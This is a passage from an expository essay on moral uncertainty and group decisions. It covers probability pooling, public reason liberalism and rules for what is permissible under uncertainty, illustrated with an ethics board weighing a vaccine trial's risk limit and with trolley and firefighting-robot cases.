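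*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct pooling method depends on how people's sources of evidence are related. Linear pooling is correct if the group is unsure which of several forecasts applies to its case. But suppose two people see the results of two independent tests, each of which raises the probability of an illness from 50% to 80%. Each result multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Linear and geometric pooling would both leave the probability at 80%. That would be right if both people had read the same test result, because 94% would count the result twice.

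For reports of 30% and 80%, linear pooling gives 55%, geometric pooling 57% and multiplying the odds 63%. All three are above 50%, but they could lead to different decisions if the group needed to be 60% sure before acting. So the ethics board would have to ask how Ana and Chloe arrived at their estimates before combining them properly.

### Facts and values as separate problems

So the right way to pool probabilities depends on evidence, but evidence about a virus has no bearing on how much weight Ben's values should have. Pivato and Tchouante conclude that pooling beliefs is a problem about knowledge, while weighing values is an ethical problem. They see no reason for one theorem to solve both problems, as the theorems of Gilboa and his co-authors and of Dietrich do.

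They therefore prove separate theorems for probabilities and values. The theorem for values uses events to which people give almost the same probability even if they disagree about nearly everything else. For example, people with very different forecasts of tomorrow's temperature would still give each digit about a one in ten chance of appearing in the temperature's tenth decimal place. If a group respects unanimous preferences between options that depend only on such events, its utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its probabilities can be anything.

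For beliefs, Pivato and Tchouante consider options with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. If a group respects unanimous preferences between these options, its probabilities must lie within the range of its members' probabilities, but its values are not restricted. The restriction on probabilities is still substantial, since it rules out the 94% in the case of the two independent tests, where both people start from 80%. Even people with the same values can agree on the wrong choice if each has only part of the evidence.

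Separating the problems would let the ethics board ask epidemiologists to estimate the injury rate without giving them any special say over the limit.

### Groups with imprecise beliefs

The theorems so far mostly assume that each person has an exact probability for everything. But Chloe might say only that the injury rate is between 0.5% and 2%. In a model economists often use, a person with a range of probabilities considers one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for every probability in the range. If neither option meets this test, the person reserves judgement.

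Using ranges of probabilities instead of exact figures makes agreement only a little easier, although ranges can overlap when exact figures differ. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that, under the Pareto principle, a group's range must lie within the range of every member whose values count. If the members' ranges do not overlap, the group must ignore someone. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), Nakamura allows people to find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. A group must then ignore someone unless all its members share a most plausible probability. Two people with almost identical ranges would fail this condition if one thought 0.9% most plausible and the other 1%.

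Unanimity can be spurious even when people have the same range of probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians considering a reform. The first would gain 30 in state A and lose 70 in state B, and the second would lose 70 in A and gain 30 in B. Keeping the present policy is worth 0 to both. Both think the probability of state A is between 20% and 80%. At 80% the reform is worth (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × −70) = 10 to the first politician, and at 20% it is worth the same to the second. So neither can say that the present policy is at least as good as the reform.

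Kurata and Nakamura ask whether a group should share its members' doubts in such cases. If it does, it cannot judge the present policy to be at least as good as the reform either, even though the reform would leave the two politicians worse off by a total of 40 in both states. They prove that a group that always shared its members' doubts would usually have to let one person's values decide everything.

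Their solution is to respect shared doubts only where people agree about the value of the outcomes. This means that, for every combination of one plausible probability from each member, the group's range must include some weighted average of those probabilities. Suppose both politicians would gain 30 in state A and lose 70 in state B, so that the reform is worthwhile only if A is at least 70% likely. One thinks the probability is between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 30%. Neither can endorse the reform. A group that adopted only the most optimistic figure, 80%, would endorse it, but the new condition rules this out because the group must also consider a figure between 30% and 60%.

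Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, finds a different obstacle to pooling probabilities. A planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted may do best to adopt one person's probabilities rather than mix several people's, because a mixture of models may have less evidence behind it than any one of them. The planner could then take everyone's values into account but rely on a single adviser for the facts.

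### When factual doubts change the weight of moral views

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, recommend that AI systems give a moral view less weight when its predictions are unreliable, and show that this can violate the Pareto principle. They return to the firefighting robot, which is now in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room contains insulin that many patients may need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has time to save either the insulin or the patient, but not both.

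The robot gives 60% weight to act utilitarianism, under which an agent judges each act by its consequences. It gives 40% to two-level utilitarianism, under which an agent follows simple rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. The left room scores higher on both views. But the robot has little computing power and cannot predict consequences well, so it multiplies a view's weight by 0.1 wherever the view's score depends on a prediction. It keeps the full weight only for the two-level view's score for the right room, which comes from a rule about saving lives. For each room, the robot then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

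| Moral view | Score for left room | Weight for left room | Score for right room | Weight for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 60% | 0 | 13% |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 40% | 3 | 87% |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right, against both views. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same thing can happen with a broad class of methods, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which combining separate groups reverses a pattern found within them. Their example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in most of the largest departments, because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil therefore consider the violation acceptable, and think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

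But the ranking reverses only because the robot uses different weights for the two rooms. The left room scores higher if the robot uses the left room's weights for both (2.2 to 1.2) or the right room's weights for both (3.61 to 2.61). The robot's doubt is also about a fact, how long the blockade will last. If the robot pooled facts and values separately, this doubt would change the probabilities and therefore the left room's score on each view. Either the left room would still rank higher on both views, or it would no longer do so on at least one, and there would be no unanimous preference to violate.

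### Averaging a limit

Separate pooling suits the dispute between Ana and Chloe, who disagree only about the risk. It is harder to apply to the limits. With equal weights, the board's average estimate of the risk is 0.7% and its average limit is 0.8%, so under separate pooling it should allow the trial. Yet if all three members accepted that the risk was 0.7%, Ana and Chloe would both think the trial wrong. No member believes 0.8% is the correct limit, and the average is above 0.2% only because Ben's limit is much higher than the others'.

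The board could instead convert the limits into utilities, as the theorems require. Exceeding Chloe's limit would then count against an option, but a large enough benefit by Ben's values could outweigh it. However, Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every member ranks options by expected utility and gives each outcome a finite utility. If Chloe thinks that no benefit could justify a risk above 0.2%, no finite utilities represent her view, so the theorem does not apply to her.

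## The view that rules must be justifiable to everyone

If a group converts Chloe's limit into a number, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. The fifth position instead makes enforcement of a rule depend on whether Chloe herself has good reason to accept it. This position is called *public reason liberalism*, and its best-known defender was the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002). Its central principle is that a state may enforce a law only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason to accept it. A law that meets this condition has *public justification*. As Barrett and Schmidt point out, the principle does not require governments to enforce every law that has public justification.

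According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, most versions of this view require that people would accept a rule, or that their own beliefs and values commit them to accepting it, even if they have not actually consented. The versions differ in scope. Rawls applied the principle to constitutions and questions of basic justice, Jonathan Quong applies it to all laws, and Gerald Gaus extended it to everyday moral rules, such as the rule that people should keep their promises.

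An ethics board is not a state, but a government might have to decide whether to legally limit the risk in trials like the one before Ana, Ben and Chloe. If it set no limit, researchers could run any trial that volunteers agreed to join.

### Why reasonable people disagree

Rawls used the term *burdens of judgement* for the causes of disagreement among intelligent people who reason in good faith. Moral concepts are complex and often have surprising implications. People also approach them with different experiences, educations and evidence, and even those who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Ben and Chloe, for example, may both care about volunteers' safety and freedom to choose, but disagree about which matters more. Rawls thought free societies would always contain such disagreements.

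In *The Range of Justice (or, How to Retrieve Liberal Sectual Tolerance)*, the philosopher Gerald Gaus compares disagreement about justice to religious disagreement. Early liberals concluded that a state should not base its laws on contested religious truths, and Gaus thinks the same should apply to contested theories of justice. In a reply to Gaus, Richard Arneson rejects the comparison. He thinks states should tolerate religions because persecution does far more harm than good, regardless of how reasonable the religions are. If he is right, the case for religious toleration does not show that a government must avoid acting on a contested view of justice when acting on it would do more good than harm.

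### Shared reasons or each person's own

Public reason liberals disagree about which reasons can justify a law or count against it. *Consensus* liberals allow only reasons that all reasonable people share, such as public safety. *Convergence* liberals, including Gaus, also allow each person's own reasons. A religious citizen and an atheist could then accept the same law for unrelated reasons, and either could reject a law for reasons the other does not share. Many convergence liberals require only that a reason be *intelligible*, meaning that others can see why it counts as a reason by the standards of the person who holds it.

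Consensus liberals can allow more laws than this suggests. Lister (2011) explains in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* that if the principle applies to the reasons behind a law, disagreement about how to weigh shared reasons does not prevent a government from acting. Since Ben and Chloe both care about safety and consent, the government could defend either of their limits. But if the principle applies to the law itself, and each person may judge it by all their own reasons, a single reasonable objection can block the law.

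Barrett and Schmidt see no general case for excluding reasons that not everyone shares. Ignoring a reason because some people reject it means treating it as having no chance of being correct, even though the person who raises it may be right.

### How Gaus selects a rule

In Gaus's procedure, each person first ranks the proposed rules and the option of having no rule on the matter. The ranking is not simply about self-interest. To accept a rule of justice, in Gaus's sense, is to be prepared to feel guilty for breaking it and to resent other people's violations. A person should rank a rule above "no rule" if the benefits of treating it this way exceed the costs, judged by everything she values. Lister reports an example in which four people rank proposals A to D:

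| Rank | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | D | B | B |
| 4 | No rule | No rule | D | No rule |
| 5 | D | C | No rule | C |

The group first drops any proposal that everyone ranks below some other proposal, though there are none here. It then drops any proposal that even one person ranks below "no rule". Betty and Doris rank C below "no rule", and Alf ranks D below it, so both are dropped. The remaining proposals, A and B, form the *eligible set*, the rules that everyone thinks are better than having no rule.

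Some further process must select one of them. *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?* (Ganghof, 2012) describes two that Gaus proposed. In an earlier book, Gaus relied on democratic voting. Majority rule would select A here by three votes to one. He later added gradual social evolution. If most people happened to settle on B, Alf, Charlie and Doris would each have reason to follow it, because they all prefer B to having no shared rule.

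Suppose the proposed legal limits for the vaccine trials are 0.2%, 1% and 2%. Ana and Chloe prefer them in that order and think any limit better than none. Ben prefers 2%, then 1%, but would rather have no limit than one of 0.2%, which he thinks would prevent too much valuable research. The eligible set contains 1% and 2%, and a majority would choose 1%.

So the group can settle on 1% even though no member believes it is the moral boundary. But Chloe would then live under a law that permits what she considers wrong. Ben can rule out her preferred limit because he would rather have no rule, whereas she cannot rule out his because she prefers it to no rule. As in bargaining, the person who minds the default less has more power.

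### Mistakes about facts

Some factual beliefs are not reasonable grounds for rejecting a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a factual claim does not count as a reason for or against a law if the available evidence shows it to be false. Suppose a law requires volunteers to stay in isolation while they are infectious, and someone objects that the virus cannot spread between people. The objection does not block the law if there is good evidence that the virus can spread this way, but it might if the evidence is unclear.

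Philosophers call this kind of correction *idealisation*. They ask what a person would have reason to accept with better information and reasoning, because otherwise confusion or stubbornness could defeat any law. Full information would end every factual dispute, but a fully informed and perfectly rational Chloe might be so different from the real Chloe that the real one would have no reason to care what the ideal one would accept. Some philosophers therefore prefer *moderate idealisation*, which assumes only adequate information and reasonably good thinking. People can then still disagree about facts that the evidence leaves open, and these disagreements can block a law just as moral ones can.

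Idealisation does not correct moral views in the way it corrects factual beliefs. If the theory counted only people with correct moral views as reasonable, a law would be publicly justified only when the true moral theory supported it, and the principle would add nothing. Arneson thinks this difference is unjustified, because people are fallible about mathematics and science too, yet still do best to follow the best guidance available. Gaus replies that even highly skilled experts reach opposite conclusions about justice, and none can settle the matter by insisting that their own reasoning is the right kind. This is a good reason to distinguish disputes that evidence can settle from those it cannot, but that is not the same as distinguishing factual disputes from moral ones, since experts may disagree just as stubbornly about the death rate early in a pandemic.

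Ganghof considers a procedure that separates the factual question from the moral one. Gaus holds that restrictions on liberty need justification, but that people whose conduct is shown to harm others must explain why it should remain legal. A legislature could therefore vote first on whether an activity causes harm, with a minority able to veto that finding, and then on whether to regulate it, with the advantage going to those who favour regulation. But legislators would have a strong incentive to misreport their factual beliefs. Someone who knew that the practices of large banks were harmful might deny it in the first vote, fearing that the second would lead to nationalisation. Ganghof concludes that a majority vote on both questions at once seems equally reasonable.

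### Support from moral uncertainty

Barrett and Schmidt ask whether a government that is uncertain about morality has reason to follow the public justification principle. They begin with an argument that both Rawls and Gaus suggested. Suppose that, for every proposed law, at least one reasonable person correctly judges whether the true moral theory supports it. Then a government that never enforced a law that any reasonable person objected to would never enforce an unjustified law.

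But it would also fail to enforce many good ones. Barrett and Schmidt call wrongly enforcing a law a *moral false positive* and wrongly failing to enforce one a *moral false negative*. The argument shows how to avoid false positives, but gives no reason to think them worse than false negatives, and it ignores how serious each mistake would be. Barrett and Schmidt therefore offer four considerations that bear on the probability and seriousness of the two mistakes:

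1. If reasonable people reject a law, there is a significant chance that they are right.
2. Public reason liberals may themselves be right that it is disrespectful to impose a law on people who reasonably reject it, or that doing so undermines trust and stability. No plausible moral view holds that public justification is bad in itself, so a person in doubt should give it some value.
3. Many moral views include a presumption against coercion, and no plausible view includes a presumption in favour of it.
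4. Public justification can be a low bar. If a law need only be better than nothing, or something people can live with, more laws will pass and those that fail will tend to carry graver risks.

Barrett and Schmidt doubt that the first three are enough without the fourth. They illustrate the value of a low bar with three possible laws and two reasonable people:

| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
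|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's view | Disastrous | OK | Great | Disastrous |
| Person 2's view | Disastrous | OK | Disastrous | Great |

If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enforce none of the three laws, which both people think would be disastrous. Under a weaker requirement, it can enforce Law 1. Someone who gave each person's moral view a 50% chance of being correct would probably also choose Law 1, as a hedge. For example, if "great" scores 10, "OK" 5 and "disastrous" −100, Law 1 has an expected score of 5, while Laws 2 and 3 each have an expected score of −45.

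The two approaches can still give different answers. With these numbers, someone more than about 95.5% sure of Person 1's view should prefer Law 2, but the public justification principle would forbid it.

The conflict is more serious when failing to act might be a disaster. Suppose a tax on meat would greatly reduce animal suffering, but some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Even a low bar for justification does not solve the problem, because those people would find a strict enough law worse than no law. If the government gives enough credence to the view that animals matter, it may still have most reason to enforce that law. Laws that protect future generations or people in other countries raise the same difficulty.

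Barrett and Schmidt conclude that governments should treat public justification as a weighty principle that stronger reasons can override. The principle should have more force when more reasonable people object to a law, and when their objections are more serious. This is a plausible compromise, but it gives up the veto that made the position distinctive. Someone must also judge when the stakes are high enough to override an objection, and citizens who disagree about whether animals matter will also disagree about how high the stakes are.

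### The danger of an empty eligible set

If every reasonable person can veto a law, perhaps no law will survive, not even one needed to maintain basic order. The main reply is that people should compare a proposed law with having no rule at all. Gaus argues that far more people agree that a society needs rules about property, personal safety and trust than agree on what those rules should be. Most people would therefore accept many rules they consider far from ideal.

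This works well for laws against violence, since almost nobody would prefer to have none. It works less well for many boundary disputes, where one side wants a prohibition and the other wants people to be free to act. If Ben thought any legal limit on the risk to consenting adults was worse than none, the eligible set for the trials would be empty, and researchers could proceed as he wished.

### The bias towards having no rule

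When no rule can be justified to everyone, the procedure defaults to "no rule", which favours the side that opposes having one. Arneson considers this default arbitrary. Some people are horrified by a minimal state that leaves the poor without decent opportunities, while others are horrified by a state that takes property to provide those opportunities. If the minimal state wins because they disagree, the theory has favoured one side from the start.

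Gaus answers that a rule is acceptable to a person only if following it would be her best response when others follow it. If ignoring the rule would serve her own values better, it falls below her baseline. He admits that this is barely the start of an answer. It explains what it means for a person to have no reason to follow a rule, but not why having no rule should prevail when people disagree.

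Gaus also defends the bias on the grounds that coercion needs a justification and its absence does not. In his earlier work, he concluded that legislatures should make it harder to pass a law than to block one, for example by requiring more than a simple majority. Ganghof objects that this protects existing laws, however coercive they are. For example, it would be harder to reduce coercion by cutting a tax rate from 80% to 20%. And if everyone agrees on which laws are in the eligible set, there is no reason to make it hard to pass one of them, because everyone thinks each is better than no law. So even people who accept a moral presumption against coercion do not have to accept a bias against new laws.

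### Who counts as reasonable

The principle requires rules to be justifiable only to reasonable people, so its implications depend heavily on who counts as reasonable. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others justifications and abide by principles that others can justify to them. They accept the burdens of judgement, refuse to suppress other reasonable views, and reason in ways that others can share. Critics object that this excludes too many people, and that philosophers could define "reasonable" to exclude anyone whose objections are inconvenient.

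A broad definition has its own problems. The philosopher Eric Mack asks about a Grand Inquisitor whose deepest commitment is to persecuting heretics. His victims have reason to reject a rule that allows persecution, but he seems to have just as much reason to reject a rule against it. Gaus replies that someone with no reason to accept any of a community's moral rules can veto only his own inclusion in that community. Its members may still protect themselves, though they cannot claim moral authority over him. Mack objects that the Inquisitor could say the same of his victims. Gaus accepts that such a conflict would be a kind of moral anarchy, but thinks philosophers should first work out how to live with the many plainly well-meaning people who still disagree.

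Barrett and Schmidt suggest that, in general, a person is reasonable about a law if her judgement of it has a significant probability of being correct. This would exclude the Inquisitor without requiring everyone to be a liberal. It would also prevent a government from dismissing people who deny that animals have moral status, since some philosophers seriously defend that view. But the definition relies on how probable it is that a moral view is correct, and people in a divided society may disagree about that too.

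### Whether the principle defeats itself

Some apparently reasonable people reject the public justification principle. If the principle must itself be acceptable to every reasonable person, it seems to fail its own test. If it is exempt, public reason liberals seem to be imposing the kind of contested moral view they tell others not to impose.

Some defenders, such as David Estlund, try to show that their version of the principle can pass its own test. It passes easily if only people who accept it count as reasonable, but then its critics' objections don't count, by definition. Others, including Gaus and Kevin Vallier, argue that exempting the principle from the test would not be arbitrary. One reason might be that the principle restricts coercion and does not itself coerce anyone. But this may not satisfy a citizen whom the state fails to protect because someone else vetoed a law.

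Barrett and Schmidt avoid the dilemma by allowing for doubt about the principle itself. On their account, a government has some reason to follow the principle as long as it might be correct, whether or not everyone accepts it. But they still need people to accept some method for handling moral uncertainty, and people disagree about those methods too.

### Disagreement about which rules are eligible

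Even people who accept Gaus's procedure can disagree about its results. Lister shows that the eligible set depends on how one groups laws. Judged on its own, a law against abortion would fail, because some reasonable people think it worse than having no such law. But one could instead compare a broad law against murder that covers some abortions, a narrow one that covers none, and no law against murder at all. Everyone would prefer either murder law to none, so both would be eligible.

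Egalitarians need to group some laws together in this way. Many people reasonably reject taxes that redistribute wealth, but few would reject a whole system of property that included such taxes if the alternative were no property rights. Lister doubts that one can group property laws together and separate abortion laws without simply choosing the results one likes.

Gaus proposes to treat two issues as separate only if no reasonable person's view of one depends on what happens with the other. This test is demanding. With two possible laws, a government can adopt both, only the first, only the second, or neither, and a person can rank these four options in 24 ways, ignoring ties. Lister finds that in only eight of these rankings can the person judge each law without knowing about the other. For example, someone who accepts property rights only if there is also support for the poor cannot judge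 property rights without knowing whether that support will exist. If even one reasonable person held such a view, the government would have to consider the two laws together, which would make it easier for contested laws to pass as part of a package.

People also disagree about how much coercion a law involves. Libertarians say that a state with redistributive taxes coerces people more than one that only protects property, and that the extra coercion needs its own justification. Egalitarians reply that a state also coerces people when it keeps them away from what others own. Counting the acts that each state forbids cannot settle this, because some freedoms matter more than others. For example, a country with many traffic lights and freedom of conscience is not more coercive than one with neither, even if it forbids more acts.

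Lister concludes that public justification cannot determine which laws people have a duty to obey, because a test for that purpose has to produce wide agreement and reasonable people would apply public justification differently. He thinks it can still be an ideal that guides citizens and lawmakers when they decide which laws to support.

The legal limit on trials shows how much the grouping matters. Considered alone, a limit of 0.2% is ineligible because Ben would rather have no limit. But if the government included it in a code that also required informed consent and medical care for volunteers, Ben would probably prefer the whole code to having no rules for medical research. The limit would then become eligible, even though neither he nor Chloe had changed their mind about anything.

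## What is permitted when it is uncertain what is permitted

A person who doubts which moral view is correct may also doubt which of her options are permissible. She could work out which are permissible from scores and probabilities, as in the second position, or she might need a separate rule for permissibility. Catholic theologians argued about such rules in the seventeenth century, when they disagreed over whether a person may act on a merely probable opinion that an act is allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that a person should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive, holding, for instance, that a person may act if the principle that allows the act is at least as probable as the one that forbids it.

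Suppose again that the whole ethics board agrees that the injury rate is 1%, and that Ben has 85% credence in the 2% limit and 15% in the 0.2% limit. The Jansenist rule forbids him to allow the vaccine trial. The Jesuit rule lets him allow or refuse it, since neither limit makes allowing it a duty. Expected choiceworthiness requires him to refuse, as before.

The Jansenist rule ignores how unlikely a wrong is, and nearly every act is wrong on some view that a person cannot completely rule out. The Jesuit rule, like My Favourite Option, ignores how serious the wrong would be, so it would permit an act that has an even chance of being murder. But the Jesuit rule can leave a person free to choose between options she does not think equally good, which expected choiceworthiness almost never does.

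### Why the highest score leaves so little choice

Kaczmarek and Lloyd's *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* illustrates the problem with a case of self-sacrifice. A runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless a bystander puts her legs in its path, which would stop it but destroy her legs. She is confident in a common-sense morality on which the rescue is *supererogatory* (good but beyond what duty requires). She also has some credence in a demanding view on which it would be seriously wrong not to save the five.

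The demanding view gives the rescue a much higher score than refusing. Common-sense morality could score the two options in three ways:

- If the rescue scores higher than refusing, it has the higher total, so she must give up her legs.
- If the two options score the same, the demanding view breaks the tie, however little credence she has in it, and she must again give up her legs.
- If the rescue scores lower, because of her own interest in keeping her legs, either option could have the higher total. If refusing does, the rule forbids her to save the five.

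She has a free choice only if the totals are exactly equal. Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that this is true whatever her credences are. Even someone 99% sure that morality leaves the decision to her would almost always find that only one option was permissible.

MacAskill and colleagues mostly count only the best option as permissible, so they could accept this result. But then someone who asks what she may do without wrongdoing cannot get an answer from their rule.

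### Counting only wrongs

One way to leave people more choice is to ignore differences between permissible options. Every permissible option scores 0, a wrong option scores below 0, with more serious wrongs scoring lower, and a person may choose any option with the least expected wrongness. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, find that this rule handles some cases well. In one of them, Sue could kill a bystander to save ten drowning people, mildly harm the bystander to save eight, or do nothing. She has 51% credence in a view that requires the killing and 49% in a view that requires her to do nothing.

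| Option | View 1 (51%) | View 2 (49%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one, save ten | 0 | −20 | −9.8 |
| Harm one, save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −20 | 0 | −10.2 |

The rule selects the mild harm, although both views forbid it. Barry and Tomlin accept this and conclude that an act can be permissible given a person's moral beliefs even if she is certain it is wrong. They compare this to cases of factual doubt, such as Jill's drugs, in which the sensible choice is certain not to be the best one.

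The rule fails when one option is certain to be permissible, because no option can score higher than 0. Suppose Sue receives $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may spend it as she likes, and 1% sure that the philosopher Peter Singer is right that she must give it all to relieve poverty. The rule requires her to give it all away, even though she thinks keeping it would be only a minor wrong if Singer is right.

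In Barry and Tomlin's other counterexample, Sue can visit either a friend or a lonely stranger in hospital. She is torn between a view on which visiting the friend is a minor wrong and one on which visiting the stranger is. Both views also permit suicide, on the grounds that people should be free to decide whether to end their own lives. Suicide is then the only option certain to be permissible, so the rule requires it, even though such a requirement is repugnant on both views.

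Barry and Tomlin trace the failure to scoring options one at a time. A view that leaves Sue free to spend her money also permits her to give it away, but it conflicts with a requirement that she do so. They compare two professors choosing a prizewinner. One names a student, A. The other wants A, B and C to share the prize for their joint work, and would rather that nobody won than that A won alone. Someone who gave the prize to A because A was on both lists would misunderstand the second professor.

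### Scoring whole sets of options

Barry and Tomlin therefore score sets of options:

1. List every possible set of options, including sets that no moral view recommends.
2. For each view, average the wrongness scores of the options in the set.
3. Subtract a penalty if the view treats the set as a whole as too restrictive. Each view gives its own preferred set no penalty.
4. Multiply each view's result by the person's credence in that view, and add up the results.
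5. Every option in the set with the highest total is permissible.

In their example, someone has 40% credence in a consequentialist view on which option A is required, B is a minor wrong (−1) and C is a serious one (−20). She has 60% credence in a view that permits all three and on which people should have a range of choices. On the consequentialist view, having a range doesn't matter, so there is no penalty for narrowing it.

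| Set | Consequentialist view (40%) | View that values choice (60%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B and C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The best set contains A and B, so she may choose either, although neither view recommends exactly that set. If she scored each option individually, only A would be permissible. Barry and Tomlin think the method would require Sue to give away some of the $30,000 but would let her do as she likes with the rest.

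The method can also give Ben a choice. Suppose that exceeding the correct limit scores −10, as before, and that the view with the 2% limit imposes a penalty of 1 on any set that contains only one option. Ben has 85% credence in that view, so a set containing only refusal scores −0.85, while a set containing both options scores 0.15 × −5 = −0.75. He may therefore allow the trial or refuse it. For Chloe, who has only 30% credence in the 2% limit, refusal alone scores −0.3 and the set with both options scores −3.5, so she must refuse.

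Barry and Tomlin use averages because a person can perform only one option from the set. If they added the scores instead, a set of a thousand minor wrongs (−1 each) would be as bad as a set containing a single atrocity (−1,000). But averaging makes a serious wrong count for less when the set contains more harmless options. Adding C to two harmless options lowers the average by about 6.7, while adding it to 99 lowers it by only 0.2. A serious wrong could then become permissible just because a person had many harmless alternatives.

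Ties cause another difficulty, which Barry and Tomlin acknowledge. Suppose the set of D and E ties with the set of D and F, and both beat the set of all three. If a person may use either winning set, she can in effect choose any of the three options, even though the set containing all three lost. Barry and Tomlin suggest that she pick one winning set and keep to it, but admit that in practice this is almost the same as letting her choose any of the three.

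The method also requires more comparisons than expected choiceworthiness does. A person must compare the seriousness of wrongs across moral views, compare the harm of restricting her choices across those views, and then weigh the two against each other.

### Permissible preferences

Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, propose a rule that does not score sets: an option is morally permissible if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of preferences that a person may morally have. If several sets of preferences are permissible, each may favour a different option, and all of those options are permissible.

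An invented version of the trolley case shows one way to apply the rule. Suppose common-sense morality lets the bystander value her legs as much as anything from one to ten strangers' lives, while the demanding view lets her value them only as much as one life. She has 90% credence in common-sense morality. If she values her legs as highly as each view allows:

- Expected utility of refusing = (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 1) = 9.1
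- Expected utility of rescuing the five = 5

Refusing is best by these preferences. If she values her legs at one life on both views, refusing scores 1 and the rescue is best. Both options are therefore permissible. Whether she may refuse now depends on her credences, as Kaczmarek and Lloyd think it should. If her credence in common-sense morality fell below about 44%, refusing would score less than 5 on any permissible preference, and she would have to save the five.

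The rule forbids some options that fall between these. Suppose she could also sacrifice her legs and save only two of the five. No preference in the range would favour that over saving all five by the same sacrifice, so it would be impermissible, even though refusing outright would be permissible.

Horton and Ross argue that the rule is less demanding than the leading alternatives, leaves room for acts that go beyond duty, and can handle indeterminate moral views. They also apply it to factual uncertainty. In a talk summary from the Australian National University, Horton adds that the rule avoids the problem of comparing stakes across theories. That problem does not arise in the trolley example, because lives are the unit of value in both views. If two views had no common unit, a person might be free to choose among many exchange rates between them, which could make many more options permissible.

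The rule still needs an account of which preferences are permissible. Chloe might say that nobody may prefer a faster vaccine to keeping each volunteer's risk below 0.2%, and Ben might disagree. They would then be disagreeing about which preferences are permissible instead of which options are.

### Reasons that justify without requiring

Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose giving each option two scores. An option's *requiring strength* is how strongly the reasons for it support a duty to choose it, and its *justifying strength* is how strongly they support its being permissible. An option is permissible if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

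The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Muñoz, who holds that people have rights over their own bodies that they can waive. On his view, the bystander's right to her legs can justify a refusal but does not require her to refuse. Singer's view is that whatever justifies an act also counts towards requiring it. In the table, the bystander considers the two views equally likely.

| Option | Requiring strength, both views | Justifying strength, Muñoz | Justifying strength, Singer | Expected justifying strength |
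|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.25 |
| Rescue the five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Refusing is permissible because 5.25 is greater than 5, and rescuing is permissible because 5 is greater than 0.5. If there were eight strangers on the track, the requiring strength of the rescue would be 8, and the bystander would have to save them.

The two scores also show a fault in counting only wrongs. Suppose one view permits both A and B, though the reasons for A are much stronger, while another view holds that B is slightly better and therefore required. A rule that counts only wrongs requires B, because choosing A risks a tiny wrong and choosing B risks none. It ignores the strong reasons for A because, on the first view, they don't make B wrong. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's rule permits both A and B.

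However, their rule can permit too much. In their own example, a person is certain that there are strong reasons against option K and moderate reasons for option J. She is 99.9% sure that nothing justifies K, but has 0.1% credence in a view on which K has a justifying strength of 100,000. K's expected justifying strength is therefore 100, which exceeds J's requiring strength of 10, so their rule permits K.

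Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that their rule still ranks K far below J, and that avoiding this result might lead to worse ones in other cases. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants a moral boundary to hold. An improbable view with extreme stakes can impose a duty under expected choiceworthiness, and under their rule it can also provide an excuse.

These repairs still use probabilities, but none derives permission from choiceworthiness scores alone. So a person needs to know what her moral views leave her free to do, as well as how they rank her options.

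### Constraints when the facts are in doubt

Someone can also be certain what a moral constraint forbids but unsure whether an act would break it. A constraint against killing innocent people cannot plausibly forbid every act that might kill one, because then it would forbid driving a friend to the airport. A natural proposal is that an act is permissible only if the probability that it breaks the constraint is below some threshold, such as 5%. Chloe's limit has this form if it comes from a constraint against seriously injuring volunteers.

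Frank Jackson and Michael Smith devised a case in 2006 to show that thresholds give inconsistent answers. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people. A rifleman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he ought to kill a skier who intends the deaths, but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware of the danger.

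- Probability that a particular skier is innocent = 4%
- Probability that at least one is innocent = 1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 7.84%

The rifleman may shoot either skier, but not both. He could try to avoid this result by judging each shot separately. But the number of bullets should not matter, and the rule would forbid him to kill both skiers with one bullet, because that shot would carry a 7.84% risk.

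Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each person who might be wronged. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, so the rifleman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The ethics board applies its limits in the same way. In a trial with 1,000 volunteers and an injury rate of 0.1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one volunteer will be seriously injured, but Chloe would allow it because each volunteer's risk is below 0.2%.

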